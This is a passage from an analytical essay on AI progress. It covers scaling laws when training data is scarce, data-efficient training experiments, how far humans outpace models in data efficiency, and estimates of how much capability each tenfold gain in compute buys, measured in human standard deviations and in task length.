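Suppose that only 1.4 trillion tokens of text exist. The old method can still use a bigger model, which shrinks the second term of the formula, but the third term doesn't change. The loss therefore can't fall below *E* + *B*/*D*^β, however much compute the developer buys.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives constants for a widely used collection of web text. With these, a model of Chinchilla's size trained on the same amount of text has a loss of about 2.02. Of this, 1.87 is *E*, and the other two terms add about 0.08 each, so the floor is about 1.95. The next table shows the old method approaching this floor and compares it with a new method that has an *m* of 100 and the same cost per token.

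| Share of the way from 2.02 to the floor | Old method's compute, relative to Chinchilla's | New method's compute, relative to Chinchilla's | Efficiency edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 50% | 7 | 0.05 | 140 |
| 90% | 685 | 0.30 | 2,300 |
| 99% | 470,000 | 0.48 | about 1 million |
| 100% | No amount is enough | 0.51 | No finite value |

The same advantage in data is worth 100 times the compute at the top of the table, but at the bottom no amount of extra compute could match it. Even then, the improvement needn't be enormous, because the new method's loss would not fall below about 1.88 with all 1.4 trillion tokens and unlimited compute.

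The formula unduly favours the old method by implying that a bigger model always helps. A model that is very large for its data tends to memorise the examples and do worse on new ones. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) adds a term for this effect. With that term, each amount of data has a best model size, beyond which the best achievable loss rises even with infinite compute. For 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was only about 250,000 parameters.

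The formula is too strict in one respect, because a developer can train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, but that the gains diminish quickly after that. Four passes would lower the floor in the example but wouldn't remove it.

### What replaces the multiplier

This problem arises in Tom Davidson's article for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Davidson wrote that AI could make thirty years of progress in one year only if efficiency increased tenfold thirty more times, or if there were a major paradigm shift that didn't need large increases in effective compute. A reader objected that any gain in capability is by definition an increase in effective compute, unless Davidson meant that the old paradigm would need infinite compute to match the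 gain.

Davidson replied with a finite estimate. He said a new paradigm might bring more than ten years of progress at the 2020–2025 rate, and more than ten orders of magnitude of effective compute as measured on the old paradigm's scale. But its algorithms might have become only slightly more efficient when measured within the new paradigm. As an example, he imagined a paradigm in which each doubling of compute improves capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today.

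That example replaces a single multiplier with a new curve. If old methods advance 15-fold a year, a thousandfold increase is worth 2.5 years of progress. Training compute that grows fivefold a year doubles about every five months, so the new paradigm would make about six years of old-style progress every year from larger training runs alone. In the formula for an edge that grows with compute, this is a *d* of about 9, compared with about a third for the Transformer against the LSTM. Language models have never shown a curve close to this one, and Davidson offered it to illustrate the units.

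When no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one, we have to measure the new method's lead in something other than old compute. We could convert its performance into years of progress at the field's past rate, or estimate how much data the old method would need to match it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) use the second measure in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They estimate how much data the old recipe would need to reach the new recipe's loss, and divide it by the data the new recipe used. This ratio stays finite when the compute ratio doesn't, and it has the same meaning as *m*.

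### What experiments on fixed data have gained

Kim and colleagues at Stanford expect data to become the limiting factor because web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute that developers use for pre-training grows fourfold each year. They trained models on only 200 million tokens and looked for the lowest loss achievable with unlimited compute.

With the standard recipe of training repeatedly on the same text and enlarging the model, loss fell to 3.75 and then rose. The researchers then made weight decay, a setting that discourages memorisation, up to 30 times stronger than usual. Loss then fell steadily as the model grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43. Training many models separately and averaging their predictions (*ensembling*) lowered the estimated floor to 3.17. Relative to the standard recipe, the two changes were worth 2.29 and 5.17 times as much data.

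The floors of 3.43 and 3.17 are extrapolations to infinitely many parameters or models. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was worth 3.75 times the data. They tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains throughout, which is some evidence that *m* stays roughly constant, though over a small range.

These results weaken the idea of an infinite edge. Before anyone strengthened the weight decay, a loss of 3.5 on this text would have seemed out of the old paradigm's reach with any amount of compute, but an ordinary Transformer could reach it afterwards. The loss floor depends on the training recipe, so a new method's infinite edge may disappear once developers using the old paradigm have a reason to make better use of scarce data. Until recently they had little reason to.

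Kim and colleagues got their largest reported gain by further training an existing language model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens scored slightly higher on three mathematics tests than a model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold gain. Part of the gain came from training on smaller batches of text, which alone raised the average score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The model that used 73 billion tokens was trained without this change.

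In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further in trading compute for data. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, saved many versions of it during training, made each new version learn partly from the one before, and combined the versions' predictions. After 960 passes through the text, their method was about 12.9 times as data-efficient as nanochat's recipe.

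Reading each token 960 times gives a *c* of about 960, so the conversion formula gives an *m*/*c* of 12.9/960, or about 1/74. A model of the same size would need only about 1/74 as much compute if it could reach the same loss by reading 1.29 billion fresh tokens once. Going from 256 passes to 960 raised the data efficiency only from about 12 to 12.9.

Other techniques may add to these gains. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that having a model rephrase the fixed text lowers an ensemble's estimated floor further. All of these methods use ordinary Transformers and spend more compute, so they would help incumbents whose data had run out but would not give a newcomer an edge while data is plentiful.

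### How far people are ahead

The experiments have improved data efficiency by factors of about 5 to 20, but people seem to be ahead of models by far more. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that a person hears and reads roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, which happens to be the amount Kim and colleagues gave their models. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Patel puts the ratio at close to a million.

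One explanation is the brain's size. It has around 100 trillion synapses, and large networks learn more from each example. Patel replies that unlimited parameters would reduce the data a compute-optimal model needs by only about tenfold. We can check this with the formula. A compute-optimal model has about equal penalties for limited size and limited text. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so it can have twice the text penalty and reach the same loss. With the constants above, the text penalty doubles when the amount of text shrinks sevenfold. The constants in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also give about sevenfold, though the paper notes that the formula fits the data relatively poorly.

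Patel's tenfold figure doesn't apply to every model. Developers often choose a small model that is cheap to run and train it on far more data than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Kim and colleagues mention models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter. Most of such a model's avoidable loss comes from its size, and the same arithmetic gives a roughly 170-fold saving from unlimited parameters. Even that saving leaves most of a 50,000-fold gap.

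A calculation in Davidson's article supports the same conclusion. It treats the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and its lifetime of learning as 10²⁴ FLOP, and finds that a well-balanced language model could reach the same loss with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute. With the constants above, that model would have about 600 million parameters and be trained on 12 billion tokens. Nobody would expect it to do an educated adult's job, so either the brain is on a different curve, as Patel concludes, or the formula measures the wrong thing.

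The ratio of tokens isn't a measurement of *m*. Gwern Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, so people have no obvious advantage on the quantity in the scaling law. Their advantage is in reasoning, acting and learning new skills. The ratio also compares unequal results, because no adult knows as many facts as a frontier model.

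If one learner reaches the same level as another with *m* times less data but *c* times more compute per token, its advantage in total compute is *m*/*c*. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times Carlsmith's central estimate of the compute a brain uses in thirty years. If a frontier model reads 20 trillion tokens, a person learns from about 1/100,000 as many, which implies that the brain does roughly 200 times as much arithmetic per token. The brain's apparent 100,000-fold advantage in data would then be worth only about a 500-fold advantage in compute.

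### Whether earlier learning explains the gap

A June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, replying to Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, argues that much of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in about thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A network that starts from random connections has to learn all of this as well as driving.

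The post's best evidence is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues with a simple video game. They hid the cues that players normally rely on, for instance making ladders and enemies look like plain blocks. Masking the main cues together raised the time people needed to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. A learning program made little use of most of those cues, so removing them hardly affected it. The experiment shows that much of what looks like fast learning is the use of earlier knowledge.

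Language models can also learn quickly once they have that knowledge. They can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example. If this is the fair comparison, a new learning method may have less room for improvement than the token counts suggest.

Byrnes replied that his argument compares learners with equal experience. No known general method could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in thirty hours. He thinks that if one existed, developers would have used it, since that would be much easier than what self-driving companies do. The post's author answered that such a system might be too big to run on a car's computer. He gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

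Earlier learning explains driving well but language poorly, because the 200 million tokens are themselves a person's early learning of language. The post suggests that the missing data comes from the senses, and estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a 2026 text collection contains. But people born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else, despite lacking what Byrnes thinks is over 99% of sensory data. Branwen adds that most of what people see is repetitive. Evolution's contribution is harder to dismiss. Patel argues that the genome is far too small to store a trained network, but it could still hold a good learning method and good goals for learning, which a new paradigm would have to reproduce.

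The post's author also expects most ways of closing the gap to use more compute, for example by planning inside a learned simulation, replaying old experience or generating extra text. This claim matters more for the size of an edge than the post's other one. Such a method would have both a large *m* and a large *c*. The results from Stanford and *q0* fit this prediction well. The brain fits it less well, because most estimates put its total compute below that of a frontier training run, though for a different set of abilities.

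Branwen proposes a method that might save both. Developers would train enormous networks on small, varied datasets for relatively few steps, with settings that stop the network from settling too early. He expects such a network to perform poorly until near the end of training and then generalise as people do. The proposal is speculative, and testing it would take models with trillions of parameters. If it worked, a large developer would probably discover this first, and intermediate results would give little warning.

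### Where a data advantage would show as a jump

Suppose a new method has an *m* of 100 and a *c* of 100. On ordinary text it ties with language models, so the general frontier stays on its old trend. In a field with little data and plenty of spare compute, the extra computation hardly matters, and the method performs as if the field had 100 times as many examples. If that field's data had been doubling every year, the method would deliver 6.6 years of progress at once.

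Bryant and Liu list several fields in which examples are hard to obtain. A physics model may need a compute-intensive simulation for each example, and a medical model needs images that experts have labelled. Patel adds robotics, where millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for complex, open-ended work.

Smaller versions of this have already happened in games, without changing the general trend in AI. The reply to Byrnes describes Dreamer 4, a 2025 system that learned a simulation of Minecraft from recordings and then practised inside it. It obtained diamonds, a long and difficult task, without playing the real game, and did substantially better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that also plans inside a learned model, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each.

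A jump of this kind can happen only if developers can't make or buy the data they lack, and often they can. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of turning compute into data, because a model's own successful attempts become its training examples. Companies also pay experts billions of dollars a year for examples of office work. In programming, mathematics and much routine work, a lack of data therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on the old method, and a data-efficient rival would have a finite edge that we could measure in compute or money.

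Measuring a data advantage in years of progress can also exaggerate its effect when the old supply of data grows slowly. If web text grows 3% a year, the 5.17-fold gain that Kim and colleagues estimate equals 56 years of growth. The field did not jump ahead by half a century, because developers had never relied on new web text alone. A data advantage should count as a jump only if the field's results improve suddenly compared with the progress developers were already making by all their methods.

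The general trend would move if the new method needed little compute per example, because its advantage would then be an ordinary efficiency edge. It would also move if text ran short and rephrasing, paid experts and automatic checking no longer made up for the shortage. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) describes the field as already entering a period of scarce data, though the frontier has so far kept advancing. The trend could also move if AI research itself turned out to be short of data. A research project can take months and yields only one example of whether its direction was good, so a method that learned good judgement from a few dozen projects could speed up progress everywhere else.

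## How much capability each tenfold gain buys

A method that learned good research judgement from a few dozen projects would matter because of what it could then do, which neither tenfold gains in effective compute nor years of progress measure directly. A jump equal to two years of progress might take an AI from the level of an average programmer to that of a very good one, or beyond any human programmer, depending on how much ability each tenfold gain adds.

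The usual unit in this debate is the *standard deviation*, which measures how widely people's abilities are spread. If skill in a profession follows a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median is better than 84% of colleagues, and someone two above is better than 98%. Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives the ranks for a profession of 2 million people. Three standard deviations above the median ranks about 2,700th, four ranks 63rd, and five is slightly better than anyone in the profession.

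### Estimates from language models

Greenblatt thinks language models have gained about 1 standard deviation for each tenfold increase in effective compute. For the period after AI can do all AI research, he uses 1.2 standard deviations, with "huge error bars".

His main evidence is GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 on exams that people also take. He converted each model's percentile among human candidates into standard deviations and took the difference. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT (US university admissions), 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE (graduate school), 1.2 on the LSAT (law school), and 1.9 in school calculus. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so the average lead of 1.2 works out to 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute. For individual exams, the figure ranges from 0.3 to 1.9.

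OpenAI's early reasoning models point to a similar figure. On programming contests and a mathematics competition, o1 beat o1-preview by about 1 standard deviation, and o3 beat o1 by about the same amount. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt guesses that the earlier step was about as large. But he is counting only the compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning used a tenth as much compute as the rest of training for o1, and as much as the rest for o3, then total compute less than doubled between them, and the gain was nearly 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in the total. Contest problems also suit reinforcement learning unusually well, so this figure wouldn't apply to most work.

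GPT-4.5 is evidence that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds less capability. In May 2025, Redwood Research described it as perhaps the only model with a solid tenfold increase, and its gains looked somewhat disappointing, possibly because its reinforcement learning was weak. All of these models come from one company, and there are too few of them to estimate the capability gain per tenfold increase to better than a factor of two or three.

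### Go programs and larger brains

Self-taught Go programs seem to have improved much faster. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned by playing against itself. Go players have Elo ratings based on their results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time (*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, 2017). Between the 15th and 40th hours of training, one version of AlphaGo Zero went from about 2,400 points, roughly the level of the 1,000th best human, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best. Greenblatt counts this as a gain of 1.9 standard deviations for a little under three times the compute, or more than 4 per tenfold increase.

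He lowers the estimate to between 2 and 4 because progress within a single training run can look misleadingly fast. A network may be too large or too small for part of the run, and changes to the learning rate can produce a late burst of improvement. The larger final version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels. He also thinks the return might be closer to 1 for a program that couldn't search possible moves while playing.

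Later ratings suggest that each tenfold increase in compute adds fewer points above human level. Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* gives about 3,700 points for Ke Jie, the best human player of the time, over 4,000 for AlphaGo Zero after three days, and almost 5,200 for an expanded version after 40 days. The expanded version had a bigger network and trained for 13 times as long, so if the hardware was similar, it gained at most about 1,050 points per tenfold increase in compute. The early part of the curve implies almost 3,800. By Greenblatt's conversion, 1,050 points is a little over 1.2 standard deviations, about the same as his figure for language models.

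Comparing separately trained programs is a better test than reading one curve. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) makes this comparison with about 200 models that play Hex, a simpler board game. Their ratings rose smoothly by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. At that rate, going from 2,400 to 4,000 points would take 1,600 times the compute instead of less than three times. Ratings in Hex and Go may not rise equally fast, but a gap this wide is a good reason to distrust the highest estimates from AlphaGo Zero.

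Greenblatt uses his range of 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold gain to answer Byrnes, who argued that a self-taught program needs little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman. Greenblatt places a skilled human 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman system 7.5 above it. He estimates that crossing this gap would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

Suppose Byrnes's hypothetical run of 2 × 10²² FLOP produced a system at the level of a skilled human. At the earlier price of $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, climbing further with a run 30 to 300 times as large would cost $400,000 to $4 million, which a small company could pay. Even the largest run would use only about 1/80 of Grok 4's training compute. But if each tenfold increase in compute added 1.2 standard deviations of capability, the same climb would take 38,000 times the compute and cost about $500 million,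 so it would need a large developer or one of the best-funded start-ups.

Other fields may not behave like Go. One participant in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* points out that a Go program always receives the result of each game and can play as many games as needed, so failed experiments cost almost nothing. In most other fields, experiments cost money and feedback is scarce.

The highest estimates come from human brains. People whose brains are one standard deviation (about 12%) larger than average have IQs about 0.3 standard deviations higher. A tenfold increase is about 20 successive increases of 12%, which would add 6 standard deviations of IQ. If the amount of data also had to grow with the size of the brain, a tenfold increase in compute would allow a brain only about three times as large, which would add 3 standard deviations. In his discussion with Byrnes, Greenblatt guessed that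 scaling up a human brain tenfold would add about 4 standard deviations.

The brain-size comparison extrapolates very far from a weak correlation, since no human brain is anywhere near ten times the average size. The correlation may also overstate the effect of size, because ageing, for example, shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways. Greenblatt gives the comparison little weight, though it raises his overall estimate somewhat. He can easily imagine the return rising to between 4 and 6 as AI nears human level, which would take AI through the human range in months or perhaps weeks, but he considers such a fast transition unlikely.

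### The same edge at different rates

Greenblatt's threshold for a jump is a 400-fold gain in effective compute, or 2.6 tenfold gains. The table shows how far that gain would take a system that starts at the median of a profession of 2 million people, and how large an efficiency edge the system would need to match the best person in the profession.

| Standard deviations per tenfold | Gain from a 400-fold edge | Resulting position | Edge needed to go from median to best |
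|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | About 9,000th | 100,000 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | About 1,800th | 15,000 |
| 2 | 5.2 | Slightly better than the best | 320 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 5.4 standard deviations above the best | 18 |
| 6 | 15.6 | 10.6 standard deviations above the best | 7 |

At a rate of 1.2, the jump turns an average professional into one of the top 0.1%. Employers would notice, but they already know what such people can do. At a rate of 4, the jump makes the system more capable than any human could be, since Greenblatt thinks human variation ends at about 7 to 9 standard deviations above the median. At that rate, an 18-fold edge would be enough to go from the median to the best. That edge equals about one year of progress for the incumbents, which grow 15-fold a year, so a method could fall well short of the two-year threshold and still have an enormous effect.

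The effect of the high rate depends on whether it applies to every method or only to the new one. If language models also began to gain 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, they would go from median to best in about a year without any new paradigm. If only the new method had this rate, each tenfold increase in its compute would add as much capability as 3.3 tenfold increases add to language models. That corresponds to a *d* of 2.3 in the formula for an edge that grows with compute, about seven times the Transformer's. Fivefold annual growth in training runs would then add 2.8 standard deviations a year with no improvement in algorithms, twice what language models gain from hardware and software together at a rate of 1.2.

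The results near the top of the human range also depend on assuming a bell curve. Greenblatt considers a simpler rule, in which each tenfold gain improves a system's rank by a factor of 20. Under this rule, a system that starts in 100,000th place would reach about 40th after a 400-fold gain. Under the bell curve, at 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold gain, it would reach about 2nd. He thinks the rank rule is probably more accurate around the level of top humans, because AI has historically taken a while to get through that range. Beyond that range, he thinks the rule predicts progress that is too slow. For example, he expects that a Go program built today with 10²⁵ FLOP would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

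His figure of 1.2 also assumes that developers use part of each tenfold gain to run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed. A 400-fold gain would therefore give them about 17 times as many copies, each working 1.8 times as fast, in addition to the higher ability. A new paradigm might not offer all of this, since a method that needs little compute to train may still need a lot to run.

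### How long machines took to cross the human range

Past progress in games offers a rough check on these rates. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). Go took more than 30 years (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). Programs for the video game StarCraft took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). Image classification took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one (AI Impacts, 2020).

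We can use the chess figure to estimate the gain per tenfold increase in compute, with two round assumptions. If computers doubled in speed every two years, chess programs had 7.4 tenfold increases in hardware speed over the 49 years. If a champion is about 7 standard deviations better than a beginner, each tenfold increase added a little under 1 standard deviation, and less once we account for better software. The comparison with training is loose because chess programs used this compute to choose moves, not to learn, but the result fits the low estimates better than the high ones.

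The decades AI took in these studies are a poor guide to how long it would take now. At 15-fold annual growth, the incumbents add 7.4 tenfold gains in effective compute in a little over six years. The studies also start from beginners, but how soon AI could overtake the best researchers depends on the range among trained researchers, which is narrower.

An average over 30 years can also hide a fast final stretch. A DeepMind (2017) chart puts the earlier Go program Crazy Stone at about 1,900 points and AlphaGo Fan, the first DeepMind program shown, at about 3,100. The next versions reached about 3,700 and 4,800. The new method covered two-thirds of the distance from Crazy Stone to the best human in one step, even though Go programs had taken decades to cross the human range. This supports Byrnes's view that we can learn little about a new method from the history of an old one. But AlphaGo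 passed through versions below, at and above the level of the best humans, and anyone following the project could see them.

### When steady gains become suddenly useful

Steady gains in ability can produce a sudden gain in usefulness, as in the earlier example of a hundred-step job that any error ruins. Task length shows this more clearly than exam scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of task AI systems complete half the time, as measured by METR, has been doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, a jump of two years' progress would be six doublings, or tasks 64 times as long. If the doubling time were seven months, the same jump would mean tasks only about 11 times as long.

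The next table shows a system whose task length starts at one hour and doubles every four months, assuming the system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work.

| Months of progress | Task length at 50% success | Chance of completing a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | About 1 in a trillion |
| 8 | 4 hours | 0.1% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 3% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 18% |
| 20 | 32 hours | 42% |
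| 24 | 64 hours | 65% |

Task length grows at the same rate throughout, but almost all of the improvement on week-long work comes in the second year. A two-year jump would bring all of that improvement at once. Greenblatt suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that systems able to do week-long tasks might come close to automating a research engineer's job, with some extra work to adapt them to it. A jump past that point could therefore speed up AI research. The same 64-fold gain would do less for a system that starts with ten-minute tasks, which would reach only about 11 hours. A system that starts at 16 hours, the lower limit that METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview, would be able to do projects that take a person about six months.

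*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives a rule of thumb in its title. For a 400-fold gain, the rule gives tasks 66 times as long, very close to the 64-fold figure. But the rule is about training compute, and the 400-fold gain includes better algorithms, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The assumption of a constant error rate may be wrong for a new paradigm. A participant in the *Foom & Doom 1* discussion suggests that people, unlike current AI systems, don't make mistakes at a fixed rate, and that this is probably their main remaining advantage. A method that noticed and corrected its own mistakes could cause a jump in the length of tasks AI can handle, even if its scores on short tests changed little.

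### Where human scales mislead

A system's average position among humans doesn't show how uneven its abilities are. Greenblatt expects that an AI equal to the best experts in a profession would already be far better than them at some parts of the job. By the same reasoning, it would be worse at others, and a single weak skill might keep it from working alone. A new method that fixed only that weakness would barely raise the average, but it could make all the system's other abilities much more valuable.

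Exams are especially misleading for the kind of system Byrnes expects, which would begin with little knowledge and learn very quickly. GPT-4's exam results mostly reflect what it learned in training, so a rate derived from them may be a poor guide to such a system.

An extra standard deviation of ability also matters much more in some jobs than in others. In AI research, the best people seem to achieve far more than the median researcher at a large company, so greater ability should keep bringing large gains up to the top of the human range. Greenblatt warns that the gains could shrink sharply just beyond that range, and that we couldn't predict this from the differences between people.

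He also proposes a method that avoids converting compute into ability. Developers could time how long AI takes to get from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, a gap he puts at about 3 standard deviations. If that took two years at the ordinary pace of progress, a two-year jump would cover the whole gap. If it took one year because AI had tripled the pace of progress, the gap would represent three years of ordinary progress, and a two-year jump would cover only 2 standard deviations. The method works only once AI has passed through that range slowly enough to be timed, so if a new paradigm crossed it between one release and the next, the measurement would come too late to serve as a warning.
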